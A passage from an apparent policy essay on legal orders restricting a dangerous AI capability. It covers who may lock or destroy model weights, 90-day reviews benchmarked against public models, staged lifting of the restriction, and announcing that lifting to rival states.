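Governments will dislike the last rule, but without something like it, a promise not to use the capability would be little more enforceable than Germany's declaration about the fleet. A compromise would require the two holders to wait 30 days and notify a judge before destroying anything. The order must also expressly authorise the destruction, because the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would otherwise require the developer to preserve the weights.

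The people on duty need authority to act without waiting for instructions. The crews at Toulon had at most about ninety minutes, but a thief with access to the weights might need only a few minutes. A night-shift engineer should be allowed to lock the model but not delete it, because the holders can undo a lock in the morning.

### Review and lifting

Reviews every 90 days would suit a restriction on a hacking capability. If downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months, the public will have something comparable by about the second or third review. Each review should repeat the comparison with public models to check whether the restriction still keeps the capability from anyone. The order should lapse unless officials can show that it does. Dangerous biological knowledge may justify longer intervals, because a filtered model takes months to train and software patches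 do not reduce the danger.

The restriction can be lifted in stages. The developer could first restore the capability to vetted defenders, then widen access as its safeguards pass further tests, and unseal the stored copy last. Inspectors should delete their own copies of the weights and customer records, but keep the access logs for a few years in case a whistleblower comes forward late. Chemical weapons inspectors have access to a converted weapons plant for ten years, which would be too long for a model that will be obsolete in two years.

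Before the government lifts the restriction, it should announce the decision, including to rivals. Otherwise, a state that had accepted the restriction could see the capability reappear and easily mistake the lawful change for a breach.
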